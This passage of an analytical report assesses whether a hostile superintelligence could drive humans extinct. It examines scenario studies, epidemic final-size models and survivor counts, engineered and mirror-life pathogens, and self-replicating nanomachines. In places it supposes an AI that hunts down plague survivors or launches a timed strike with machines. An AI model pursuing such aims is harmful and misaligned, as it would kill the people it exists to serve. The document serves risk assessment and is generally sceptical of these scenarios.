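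Their account of an autonomous AI overlaps with RAND's requirements. It covers the AI's capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, along with the weakness of the safeguards around it. Unlike RAND, they don't treat these as a checklist, because an AI with little autonomy could still help someone who wanted to do harm, and a single action might matter even if the AI then stopped. RAND's conditions are clearer to check, but their approach is less likely to miss a route that doesn't fit those conditions.

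In engineering, a failure-mode analysis often includes scores for how frequently each fault occurs and how easily people detect it. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no such scores and estimate no probability of extinction. They do set out how the probabilities would fit together. Let C be a specified AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E be the event that humanity suffers at least one of three permanent losses: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Then

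P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three losses if C happens. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a probability of 10% and Q is 95%. The first part is then only 0.5%. If permanent disempowerment without any such catastrophe has a probability of 2%, the total is 2.5%, and most of it comes from the part that a study of disasters would leave out.

They also explain why assessing disasters separately can mislead when the disasters share causes. If two essential services each have a 10% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 0.2 whether or not they are connected. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time, but if both depend on the same faulty AI model and always fail together, both fail 10% of the time. The risk of extinction depends far more on the chance that several protections fail at once than on the average damage.

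In a similar study, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that writers on AI extinction rarely give concrete steps from today's systems to a catastrophe. Chin maps such steps for six kinds of risk, including biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control, to find where people could intervene. But the weapons pathway ends with mass injury and loss of life, and Chin counts several million deaths as catastrophic. The map leaves out survivors, the follow-up stage and the AI's own maintenance, so it covers only the beginning of an extinction scenario.

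None of these methods can show how likely extinction is. The researchers choose which scenarios to examine, so the share they find feasible doesn't estimate the probability of extinction. "Plausible" can mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million. "Very hard" depends partly on who is trying, and a superintelligence would by definition be better at planning than the people who made that judgement. Studies of other extinction risks face the same problem. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature on possible causes, describes deep uncertainty and methodological challenges in studying human extinction at all.

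### Exercises with officials

Another kind of scenario study puts people into an imagined crisis and records what they decide. RAND has run a series called "Day After AGI", about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

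The participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability the United States needed. Their other recommendations depended heavily on their answers to a few disputed questions. One was whether AI is a "game changer" for biological threats or only makes existing ones somewhat worse. Another was whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Others were what should trigger escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

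These exercises provide no evidence about whether such a virus is possible, because the designers wrote it into the scenario. This one also doesn't test a hostile AI, because humans cause all the problems in it. Rich Girven, a co-author of the report, says the goal of the series is preparedness, not prediction.

An earlier exercise in the series used a scenario closer to a hostile AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played the US president's most senior national security advisers and recommended a response. Here too, the players could show how a government might react, but not how well a superintelligence would fight.

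The exercises help address how much time people would have, a question RAND's extinction study left open. In the study's pathogen scenario, isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction, and those that aren't already cut off can isolate themselves only if a warning reaches them before the disease does. A pathogen that spread unnoticed for long enough, like the one in *AI 2027*, would reach most of them before any warning did.

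## Could engineered plagues kill everyone? Disease models and the historical record

People survive an epidemic by never catching the disease or by recovering from it. Standard epidemic models count these two groups separately, and for a very lethal disease the people who never catch it matter far more. This fits the RAND team's view that isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction by disease.

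### How far a disease spreads

Epidemiologists start from the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one sick person would infect if everybody else were susceptible. *Final size and convergence rate for an epidemic in heterogeneous population* (2020) states that a disease can cause an epidemic if its R0 is above 1 but not if it is below 1. With an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. The growth slows as the disease runs out of people to infect, and an epidemic usually ends before everyone has caught it.

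The final-size equation gives the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *a*, in a well-mixed population, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else:

a = 1 − exp(−R0·a)

Suppose a share *a* of the population catches the disease and each infected person makes R0 infectious contacts. The population then receives an average of R0·a infectious contacts per person. If the contacts fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0·a). People who receive none escape infection, so 1 − a = exp(−R0·a). *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) also describes this equation as a consistency condition and stresses that R0 alone determines *a*.

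A disease with an R0 of 1.5 would eventually infect 58% of people, one with an R0 of 2 would infect 80%, and one with an R0 of 5 would infect 99.3%. Out of 8.2 billion people, 57 million would escape infection at an R0 of 5, and about 370,000 would escape at an R0 of 10. At an R0 of about 23, the expected number of people who escape infection falls below one. Lethality affects these figures only by changing R0, since people who die quickly have less time to infect others.

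In theory, then, a contagious enough disease could infect everyone. But *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) lists the equation's assumptions, including that everyone is equally susceptible and that infected people transmit the disease to randomly chosen members of the population. A sick person in Lagos would have to be as likely to infect a farmer on a remote island as a next-door neighbour. The equation also ignores changes in behaviour, such as staying at home when people start dying.

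Differences between people usually make an epidemic smaller. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. This result can reverse if two populations are matched by something other than the ordinary average. A well-mixed model's estimate is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of a real epidemic.

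### Counting the survivors

If N is the population and *f* is the share of infected people who die, then

survivors = N[(1 − a) + a(1 − f)]

The survivors of a plague are the people who never catch it and those who catch it and recover. If a disease infects all 8.2 billion people and kills 99.99% of them, 820,000 survive. If the same disease never reaches 2% of the population, about 164 million more people survive.

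An attacker could try to solve this problem with deadlier diseases. Suppose three diseases each kill 99% of the people they infect, and surviving one doesn't affect anyone's chance of surviving the others. Only one in a million people infected with all three would survive, which leaves about 8,000 of the people reached. The other 164 million people are never infected. The table gives the number of survivors for several combinations.

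| Share of infected people who die | Disease reaches everyone | Disease misses 0.01% | Disease misses 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 82 million | 83 million | 244 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 1.6 million | 165 million |
| 99.9999% (three diseases at 99%) | 8,200 | 828,000 | 164 million |
| 100% | 0 | 820,000 | 164 million |

If a disease never reaches 2% of people and kills more than about 98% of those it infects, most survivors are people it never reached. Beyond that point, higher lethality adds little to the death toll, and humanity's survival depends mainly on how many people the disease misses.

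These figures rely on two assumptions. The first is that surviving one disease doesn't make a person in the reached group more likely to survive the others. If the same 1% survived all three, 80 million people in that group would live instead of 8,000. The second is that every disease misses the same 164 million people. If each missed a random 2% instead, only about 217,000 people in the world would survive all three. A community remote enough to escape one disease would probably escape the next as well, so 164 million seems more realistic, unless the attacker could find out who had escaped and go after them.

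The formula also treats all survivors alike. Eight thousand people who happened to recover would be scattered across the world, about ten of them in a city of ten million, and many might never find one another. An island the plague never reached would still have families, and neighbours who knew how to fish or farm.

However, the formula counts only deaths from the disease itself. *Extinction of the human species* describes a "wildfire" scenario by Gopal and colleagues, in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement until civilisation collapses. The collapse could kill people who were never exposed to the disease. The 2% is only an illustration, and the true figure would depend on how much warning people had and how well they could isolate themselves.

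### What past pandemics did

Historians commonly estimate that the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. The 1918 influenza pandemic spread around the world but killed a much smaller share of the population. *Extinction of the human species* puts its toll at 1–5% of the world's population, with estimates ranging from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths.

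The worst case on record is the depopulation of the Americas after European colonists arrived. The same review cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population. The deaths came from many outbreaks of several diseases over more than a century, and war, forced labour and hunger made the outbreaks deadlier. A tenth of the population survived, which would be 820 million people in today's world.

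The review's author thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way it could happen. He finds it more plausible that disease could be one of several causes.

Human history is biased evidence on whether a plague could kill everyone, because an extinct species can't study its own past. Other animals provide a better test, since people can study the species that disease did wipe out.

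### When disease can finish off a species

Disease has rarely been the known cause of an extinction. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) cites a count that attributed only 31 of 833 extinctions (3.7%) to disease. McCallum and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, as do MacPhee and Greenwood in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (2013), because evidence of disease tends to disappear along with the animals.

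The rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, are an example of the difficulty. Black rats arrived there in 1899, and within about a decade both native rat species seemed to be extinct. Researchers later tested museum specimens of the native rats and found a parasite common in black rats, but only in specimens collected after the black rats arrived. This finding, along with reports from the time of many sick native rats, makes disease a likely cause. But nobody can test how deadly the parasite was to the native rats, because none are left.

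Ecologists explain that such cases are rare because many diseases spread less when their hosts live less densely. If a disease has an R0 of 5 and contacts fall in proportion to density, each case leads to only one more when the population has shrunk to a fifth of its original size. Below that density the disease dies out, and some hosts remain. *Pathogens and planetary change* (2025) therefore describes outbreaks of virulent disease as often self-limiting. In 2015, for example, a normally harmless bacterium killed 60% of the world's saiga antelope during unusually warm, humid weather, but the species survived.

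McCallum and colleagues explain when this protection fails. A disease can keep killing a rare species if another species carries it without dying, or if the pathogen persists in soil or water. It can also do so if its transmission depends little on density, as with sexually transmitted diseases and some insect-borne ones. A very small population can also die out by chance, which is one reason so many known cases come from islands.

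Amphibian chytrid fungus meets several of these conditions. The amphibian trade spread it around the world. It has driven more than 70 species extinct and endangered about 500, more than any other known vertebrate pathogen. Tadpoles and tolerant species carry the fungus, and it moves through water, so it persists while the vulnerable frogs decline. Some species now show signs of recovery.

At least 12 species of Hawaiian birds disappeared around the time that observers first detected avian malaria there, but several others survive at high altitudes, where it is too cold for the disease to spread. It could presumably kill those birds too if it reached them.

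Humans are unlike most of the animals that disease has wiped out, because there are billions of us, spread across every inhabited continent. But disease usually spreads more slowly as a population thins out, and some of that protection might be weaker for people than for antelope. Survivors of a pandemic might gather for food and safety, and they would still share homes. Animals might also carry the disease to groups that had cut themselves off from other people. A disease that spread only through human contact would probably die out while some people were still alive.

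### What a designer could change

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. A strain that kills its host before passing to another leaves fewer descendants, so selection often works against high lethality. But a pathogen can be very deadly to a species it has only just encountered, and one that spreads through the environment may spread almost as well after its host dies.

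The history of natural diseases can't rule out an engineered one that kills everyone. Someone designing a disease could aim for killing rather than spread, and the epidemic might end before evolution made the disease milder. A hostile AI could also watch for survivors and act against them.

The long survival of the human species is limited as evidence in the same way. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that causes unrelated to human activity have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of driving us extinct. This bound doesn't cover weapons that didn't exist during the period they studied.

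But freedom from the usual limits doesn't prove that a designer could succeed. Some natural diseases are highly contagious and others are highly lethal, but that doesn't show that one organism could be both to the degree needed. It would also have to kill people who differ in age, genes and previous infections, and the designer would have to get this right without a full-scale test.

An engineered pathogen could also evolve after release. In 1950, Australia introduced the disease myxomatosis to control its rabbits. At first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years milder strains became common, and the surviving rabbits evolved some resistance. People reproduce too slowly to evolve resistance during one epidemic.

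Experts disagree widely about how likely an engineered plague would be to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely, though not impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the coming century, but that includes permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Neither judgement applies directly to a hostile superintelligence, because both depend partly on whether anyone capable of such an attack would want to carry one out.

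### Mirror bacteria

Most plagues have to pass from person to person, so distance protects people. It might not protect them from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the ones in ordinary life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, argued that nobody should create such bacteria.

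Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. Evolution couldn't reverse all of these molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium, in which they are all reversed, would have to be made in a laboratory. The scientists thought this was at least a decade away.

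Some members of the group had hoped to make mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the group asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. Several who had expected to find a flaw came to share the concern.

Their main medical concern is that the immune system recognises invaders largely by shape. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, told Ornes that he wasn't worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering that immune cells first have to detect the invader, break up its proteins and display the pieces to other cells, and that all of these steps depend on handedness. In experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite, mirror proteins resisted this breakdown and didn't reliably trigger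 antibodies.

In *Microbial Primer*, the bacteriologists Cooper and Sweere (2026), one of whom signed the original warning, compare the likely effect of a mirror bacterium to that of rare inherited immune disorders. People with these disorders lack either many of the immune system's detectors or the ability to display pieces of an invader, and at least 40% of them die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium might get past both defences at once.

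A mirror bacterium would lack the specialised tools that ordinary pathogens use to invade the body. But bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, and Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria could do harm just by multiplying unchecked. They also acknowledge that some defences don't depend on handedness. Some immune cells, for instance, can swallow even latex beads, and would still use reactive chemicals to attack any mirror bacteria they swallowed. If the body's defences work in parallel, the intact ones could partly make up for those that fail, but if each depends on the one before, a single failure could disable the whole response.

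Outside the body, viruses kill more bacteria than anything else does, but they couldn't reproduce in mirror bacteria. Microscopic predators would also struggle to digest mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that these bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

This matters for estimates of how many people would survive because the environment would become a reservoir. People in a village that had closed its roads could still be exposed to the bacteria through soil, water or animals, repeatedly and for years. Their crops might become infected too. Over time, the share of people the disease never reached could shrink towards zero, which is much less likely with a disease that needs human contact to spread.

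The warning is not a prediction of human extinction. Antibiotics whose molecules have no handedness might work against mirror bacteria, and treatment or shelter could protect some people. Adamala and colleagues expect such measures to give only limited or local protection, because nobody could apply them across the whole biosphere. Nobody has observed how fast mirror bacteria would spread or how many infected people would die, so *a* and *f* are both unknown.

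Two of the people who wrote the warning said in Think Global Health that it is hard to imagine anyone wanting such an indiscriminate weapon, except perhaps extremists. An AI that didn't depend on people, crops or other living things would have less reason to avoid using one.

### Who disputes the warning

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist whose laboratory works on mirror-image molecules, has published the main dissent. Zhu (2025) argues in Nature that creating a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Researchers don't yet know how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He suggests treating the first such cell as a checkpoint, since there would still be time afterwards to introduce rules against harmful mirror organisms.

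Zhu also questions the immunological argument. Experiments on isolated mirror proteins may underestimate the body's response to a whole bacterium, which would also carry complex sugars called glycans. Natural glycans are less uniform in handedness than proteins, so the immune system might recognise their mirror forms better. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington doubts that mirror organisms will exist soon or necessarily be dangerous. He told Ornes they were "about position 382 on my list" of sources of harm to humanity, although he wants more study.

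Another objection is that mirror bacteria might starve. The preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) uses mathematical models of mirror and ordinary microbes competing for food. Mirror bacteria couldn't readily use many common nutrients, and ordinary microbes would compete with them for nutrients that have no handedness. In the models, these constraints limited the growth and persistence of mirror bacteria under a broad range of conditions.

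Cooper and Sweere agree that poor nutrition would slow mirror bacteria's growth but think it wouldn't starve them, and they expect evolution to broaden the bacteria's diet. A population grows whenever births exceed deaths, even if births are slow. Suppose an ordinary bacterium's births and deaths balance at 100 a day. A mirror version with 40 births a day would grow if it had 20 deaths and shrink if it had 50. The disagreement is about whether escaping predators would reduce deaths by more than hunger and competition would reduce births. Nobody can measure this directly without making the organism, but experiments that put ordinary bacteria in mirror nutrients could narrow the range of estimates.

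The objections about food and immunity are more relevant to extinction than the objection about feasibility. A superintelligence might shorten research that human scientists expect to take decades, but it couldn't make mirror bacteria thrive in an environment that wouldn't support them.

### Steps since the warning

Scientists have moved quickly towards voluntary restraint. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. The two writers in Think Global Health believed that all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ornes reports that UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that major funders such as the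 Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have refused to pay for work leading to them.

Researchers still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict, because some of the same molecules could make useful medicines. Adamala and colleagues want to allow most work on individual mirror molecules but stop anyone from making certain components of a complete cell. Zhu thinks moratoriums on basic research are premature.

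Governments have done less. As of July 2026, they had not yet set out policy responses, according to Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. In a strategy published the same month, RAND urges the United States to work with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint before the first mirror organism exists (summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*).

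RAND's *Mirror Life* project aims for a world in which everyone able to create mirror life chooses not to. That approach could work with scientists and governments, because mirror life would harm them too. A hostile AI might not have that reason to hold back, in which case protection would depend on how hard mirror life is to create and on people's ability to notice and stop the work.

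## Physics and laboratory work on nanotechnology as a weapon

Mirror bacteria would still be bacteria, which biologists know a lot about. The self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario are further from anything that exists. The scenario works only if such machines can be built, can multiply quickly in the wild, and can all strike at a set time once they have spread.

### Drexler's proposal

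In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that machines could instead hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen place, so that their position determined which bond formed. This is called mechanosynthesis. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described "assemblers", tiny devices that would build things this way. An assembler that could make all its own parts could build a second one, and those two could build two more.

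Drexler warned from the start that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas, 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*). This became known as the "gray goo" problem. The idea of self-copying machines is older than Drexler's book. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that people would learn to build them in the next century (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

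By 2003, Drexler was describing a tamer device, a nanofactory that would fit on a desk. Inside, computers would control small devices that joined molecules into parts, and larger devices would assemble the parts into products, including more nanofactories. He expected it to be extremely productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often.

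A nanofactory could make weapons, but it could copy itself only where somebody supplied power and prepared materials, so it couldn't spread through a forest. The free-living replicator that Yudkowsky's scenario needs would be harder to make, because it would have to find its own food, break it down and build a copy from the pieces, using only machinery that fits inside a speck of dust.

### The dispute with Smalley

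Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He and Drexler argued about this in letters published in a chemistry magazine. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters.

Smalley's first objection was that an assembler would need a "finger" to control each atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while it reacts, so the machine only has to hold the molecule in the right place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, also work without fingers.

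Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could build. Enzymes work in water, he said, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and no living thing makes steel or silicon crystals. The machine would have a living thing's weaknesses if it was based on water, and would otherwise need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler chose the second option. In his nanofactories, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together without liquid, and keeping the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but not the one you wanted. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

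Smalley's argument about fingers fails against Drexler's actual proposal. The disagreement about the list is harder to settle by argument, because it depends on how many useful reactions work reliably when a machine controls only the positions of the molecules. In 2003, neither man had experimental results that could settle it.

### The National Academies' review

Three years later, the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) examined whether anyone could manufacture things this way. It found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface at the scale of atoms, but described a "vast gulf" between the slow, difficult experiments of the time and factory production. If the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving about every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046.

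The committee thought the proposed machines would need a very low error rate, a very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. Drexler and others had argued on technical grounds that this was achievable. But the reliability of such systems is very hard to predict, according to the Foresight Institute's summary of the review, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Drexler co-founded the institute.

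Errors accumulate over a long sequence of steps. If each step works 99% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps finishes without an error 37% of the time, and a sequence of 1,000 steps does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. Freitas estimates that even a basic self-contained assembler would need at least 70 million atoms. A machine that placed them one at a time, with an average of one error per 70 million placements, would build a flawless copy only 37% of the time. A good design could tolerate some errors and correct others, as living cells do, but the correcting machinery would add parts to copy.

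### The attempt to build with diamond

Researchers were moving single atoms well before the review. They used the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that a tiny current crosses the gap. The current changes with the distance, so the microscope can map individual atoms, and the tip can also move them. In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials in xenon atoms on nickel.

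Those atoms were only weakly attached to a very cold surface. Strong materials such as diamond depend on covalent bonds, which are much harder to control. In the 1990s, researchers learned to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon with a current from the tip. By 2004, a group had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal.

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a much more ambitious project, the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build with diamond because it is strong and stiff. They planned to place atoms on diamond first, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel and finally build a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

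Almost all of the published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but the pair didn't stay there in four out of five trials. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time. The calculations also showed that two of these tools would fuse if their working ends touched, which would be a problem for running thousands of them side by side.

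Only one experimental group joined the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas. His group gave up on diamond after ten months. Individual atoms on the relevant diamond surface are so hard to see that apparently only one group in the world had ever done it, and without an image the researchers couldn't tell whether a placement had worked. They switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have faded out in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

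The programme fell far short of its plan, but that isn't strong evidence that nanofactories are impossible. Its researchers had less money than they wanted, and Drexler had chosen diamond largely as a test case, so another material might be easier.

### Silicon in 2025 and 2026

Work on silicon has since gone much better. Freitas and Merkle helped write three recent preprints from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing.

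Researchers have long struggled to repeat reactions that involve a microscope's tip, because they rarely know how the atoms at its end are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the usual setup. They scattered tall molecules over a surface and moved a flat-ended silicon probe above them. Each molecule acted as a tip that could image the probe and react with it. With the voltage set to zero, so that movement alone drove the reaction, they removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

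Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same method to add carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, touched the site to a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, and pulled away, leaving the pair on the site. Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms. They also built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, and the steps succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the steps are independent, all four would succeed about 70% of the time.

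Results were less reliable on silicon without the protective layer of hydrogen. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials and often removed a silicon atom instead. This limited planned sequences to about five steps. The team then redesigned the molecule, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 trials.

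These results count against Smalley's claim that such chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid. They also partly support his warning about unwanted reactions, since on bare silicon the team got the wrong reaction almost half the time. There are now a few reliable reactions, where before there were none.

All three papers come from one company, which has filed patents on parts of the work. Blue and colleagues haven't made their data public. The researchers use microscope images, simulations and the behaviour of their molecules to infer what they built. They give detailed reasons for their interpretations, but the case would be much stronger if an independent group repeated the experiments.

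Even if the reported results are correct, they are far from a weapon. Freitas's basic assembler would have nearly four million times as many atoms as the largest carbon pattern. The team used a fresh molecule for each carbon transfer, and chemists had to make those molecules by ordinary methods. The experiments took place in a near-perfect vacuum at −196°C or colder. Nobody has built a moving part this way, let alone a machine that feeds and copies itself outdoors.

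A superintelligence might cover this distance much faster than people, but both programmes suggest that it would need to experiment. Moriarty's group stopped because of an imaging problem that no calculation about tools could have solved. In the carbon experiments, the bond that usually broke was the one that a simple comparison had rated as slightly stronger. A fuller simulation did reproduce the transfer, so better theory can replace some experiments. An AI with access to many microscopes could also run them at the same time.

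### What living cells prove

Defenders of the scenario often reply that self-copying molecular machines already exist, because every living cell is one. Cells contain ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to build proteins, and those proteins do most of the copying. The fastest bacteria can double in 15 to 20 minutes. Cells therefore settle the most general question by showing that physics allows microscopic machines to copy themselves from simple ingredients.

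The reply doesn't show that a machine could be much tougher than a cell and still copy itself. Freitas points out that the fastest bacteria can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. The machines in the scenario would reproduce like bacteria and be as tough as diamond, and nothing known does both.

The two properties may even conflict. Many of a cell's parts assemble themselves through weak bonds, so parts that fit badly tend to separate and get another chance to fit properly. The bonds in diamond are so strong that a misplaced atom tends to stay where it is. The machine would therefore have to place nearly every atom correctly or use a lot of energy fixing mistakes.

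However, evolution's failure to produce such a machine is weak evidence that nobody could, since evolution never produced a jet engine either. There are also many possibilities between an ordinary cell and a diamond robot. The National Research Council describes proteins that contain building blocks not found in nature and enzymes that work at unusually high temperatures and pressures. An altered cell could probably be somewhat tougher than a natural one, and mirror bacteria, which contain no diamond, might escape most of their predators.

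The less a design resembles a living cell, the weaker the evidence cells provide that it would work. Cells are good evidence that a heavily altered bacterium could reproduce, but such a weapon would probably keep many of a bacterium's weaknesses.

### Seventy doublings

The scenario gets much of its force from the speed of repeated doubling. Suppose the first machine weighs one picogram (a trillionth of a gram), which is roughly the weight of a bacterium. A thousand tonnes is 10^21 picograms, so the number of doublings *n* needed to reach that weight is given by

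2^n = 10^21, so n = 21 / log10(2) ≈ 70

The time this takes depends almost entirely on how long each doubling lasts.

| Time per doubling | Time to reach 1 kilogram (50 doublings) | Time to reach 1,000 tonnes (70 doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 17 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 day | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1 month | 4 years | 6 years |

The starting weight matters much less. Starting with Freitas's smallest assembler, which would weigh about 600 times less than a picogram, would add only nine doublings. Starting from a picogram, the machines together would weigh less than about a kilogram for the first 50 doublings, so there would be very little to find for most of this time.

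A thousand tonnes of machines weighing a picogram each would come to about two million per square metre if spread evenly over the Earth's surface, or about an eighth of a gram per person if divided equally among 8.2 billion people.

The calculation assumes that every machine survives and always finds what it needs. If 10% of the machines failed in every generation, reaching 1,000 tonnes would take about 82 generations instead of 70. If half of them failed, the population would never grow. Bacteria show how unrealistic unlimited doubling is. A single bacterium that kept doubling every 20 minutes would have descendants weighing more than the Earth after about 44 hours, but real bacteria run out of food or are eaten.

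### Energy, materials and heat

Freitas examines these limits for machines that eat living things. He assumes they would be built largely of carbon, which is scarce in rocks but makes up about 23% of living matter by weight. Plants and animals could also supply energy, whereas rocks contain very little that is usable.

He considers 100 seconds a reasonable time for a minimal machine to copy itself. If nothing else limited them, one such machine and its copies could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours. The real process would be slower, for several reasons.

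The first is distance, because machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to reach the other side of the world. Releasing them in many places would shorten that time.

Shortages of some elements could also slow the machines down. The designs that Freitas examined contain a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things or the Earth's crust, and he calculates that waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. At worst, a 20-minute doubling would take almost 14 hours, and 70 doublings would take 40 days instead of one. A design that used less sulphur would avoid some of this delay.

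The strictest limit is heat. Freitas estimates that such machines would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. Most of the growth happens at the end, so the last doubling would release an enormous amount of heat. If it took less than about 12 days, the Earth's average surface temperature would exceed the boiling point of water. Keeping the warming to about 4°C, roughly the level Freitas thought climate scientists would notice immediately, would require the process to take about 20 months.

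Machines that multiplied quickly would therefore be given away by their heat, while slower growth would leave people months to find them by other means. Freitas concludes that, in every scenario he examined, watchful monitoring could detect the machines early enough for people to respond. The heat limit would be much weaker if machines could build with a thousandth of the energy. Drexler thought this was possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could do it.

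However, Freitas's reassuring conclusion about heat doesn't apply to a stock of 1,000 tonnes. Building that much at 100 megajoules per kilogram takes about as much energy as a large power station produces in 28 hours. If the stock doubled every 20 minutes, the last doubling would release about 42 gigawatts. That heat would be obvious if it all came from one site, but spread around the world it would be less than a millionth of the sunlight the Earth receives. In his example, heat starts to limit growth only at about 50 million tonnes, 50,000 times as much.

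Freitas studied machines that kill by consuming the biosphere. An eighth of a gram of machines per person couldn't do that, so the machines in a timed strike would have to be far deadlier for their weight. Their heat would also be much harder to detect, so people would have to detect the machines directly.

### What a timed strike would require

For Yudkowsky's simultaneous strike to be physically possible, the machines would have to spread worldwide, reach every person, stay undetected and all act at the right time.

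Worldwide spread has clear precedents. Wind carries dust and microbes between continents, and fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s reached the whole planet. Unlike fallout, though, the machines would have to find food and keep working after they landed. Fallout also settled very unevenly, and some places would likewise get far fewer machines than the average of two million per square metre.

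The second requirement has no full precedent. Some industrial chemicals are now in the blood of nearly everyone researchers test, but that took decades. The machines would have to reach everyone in lethal amounts, including people in submarines or behind good air filters.

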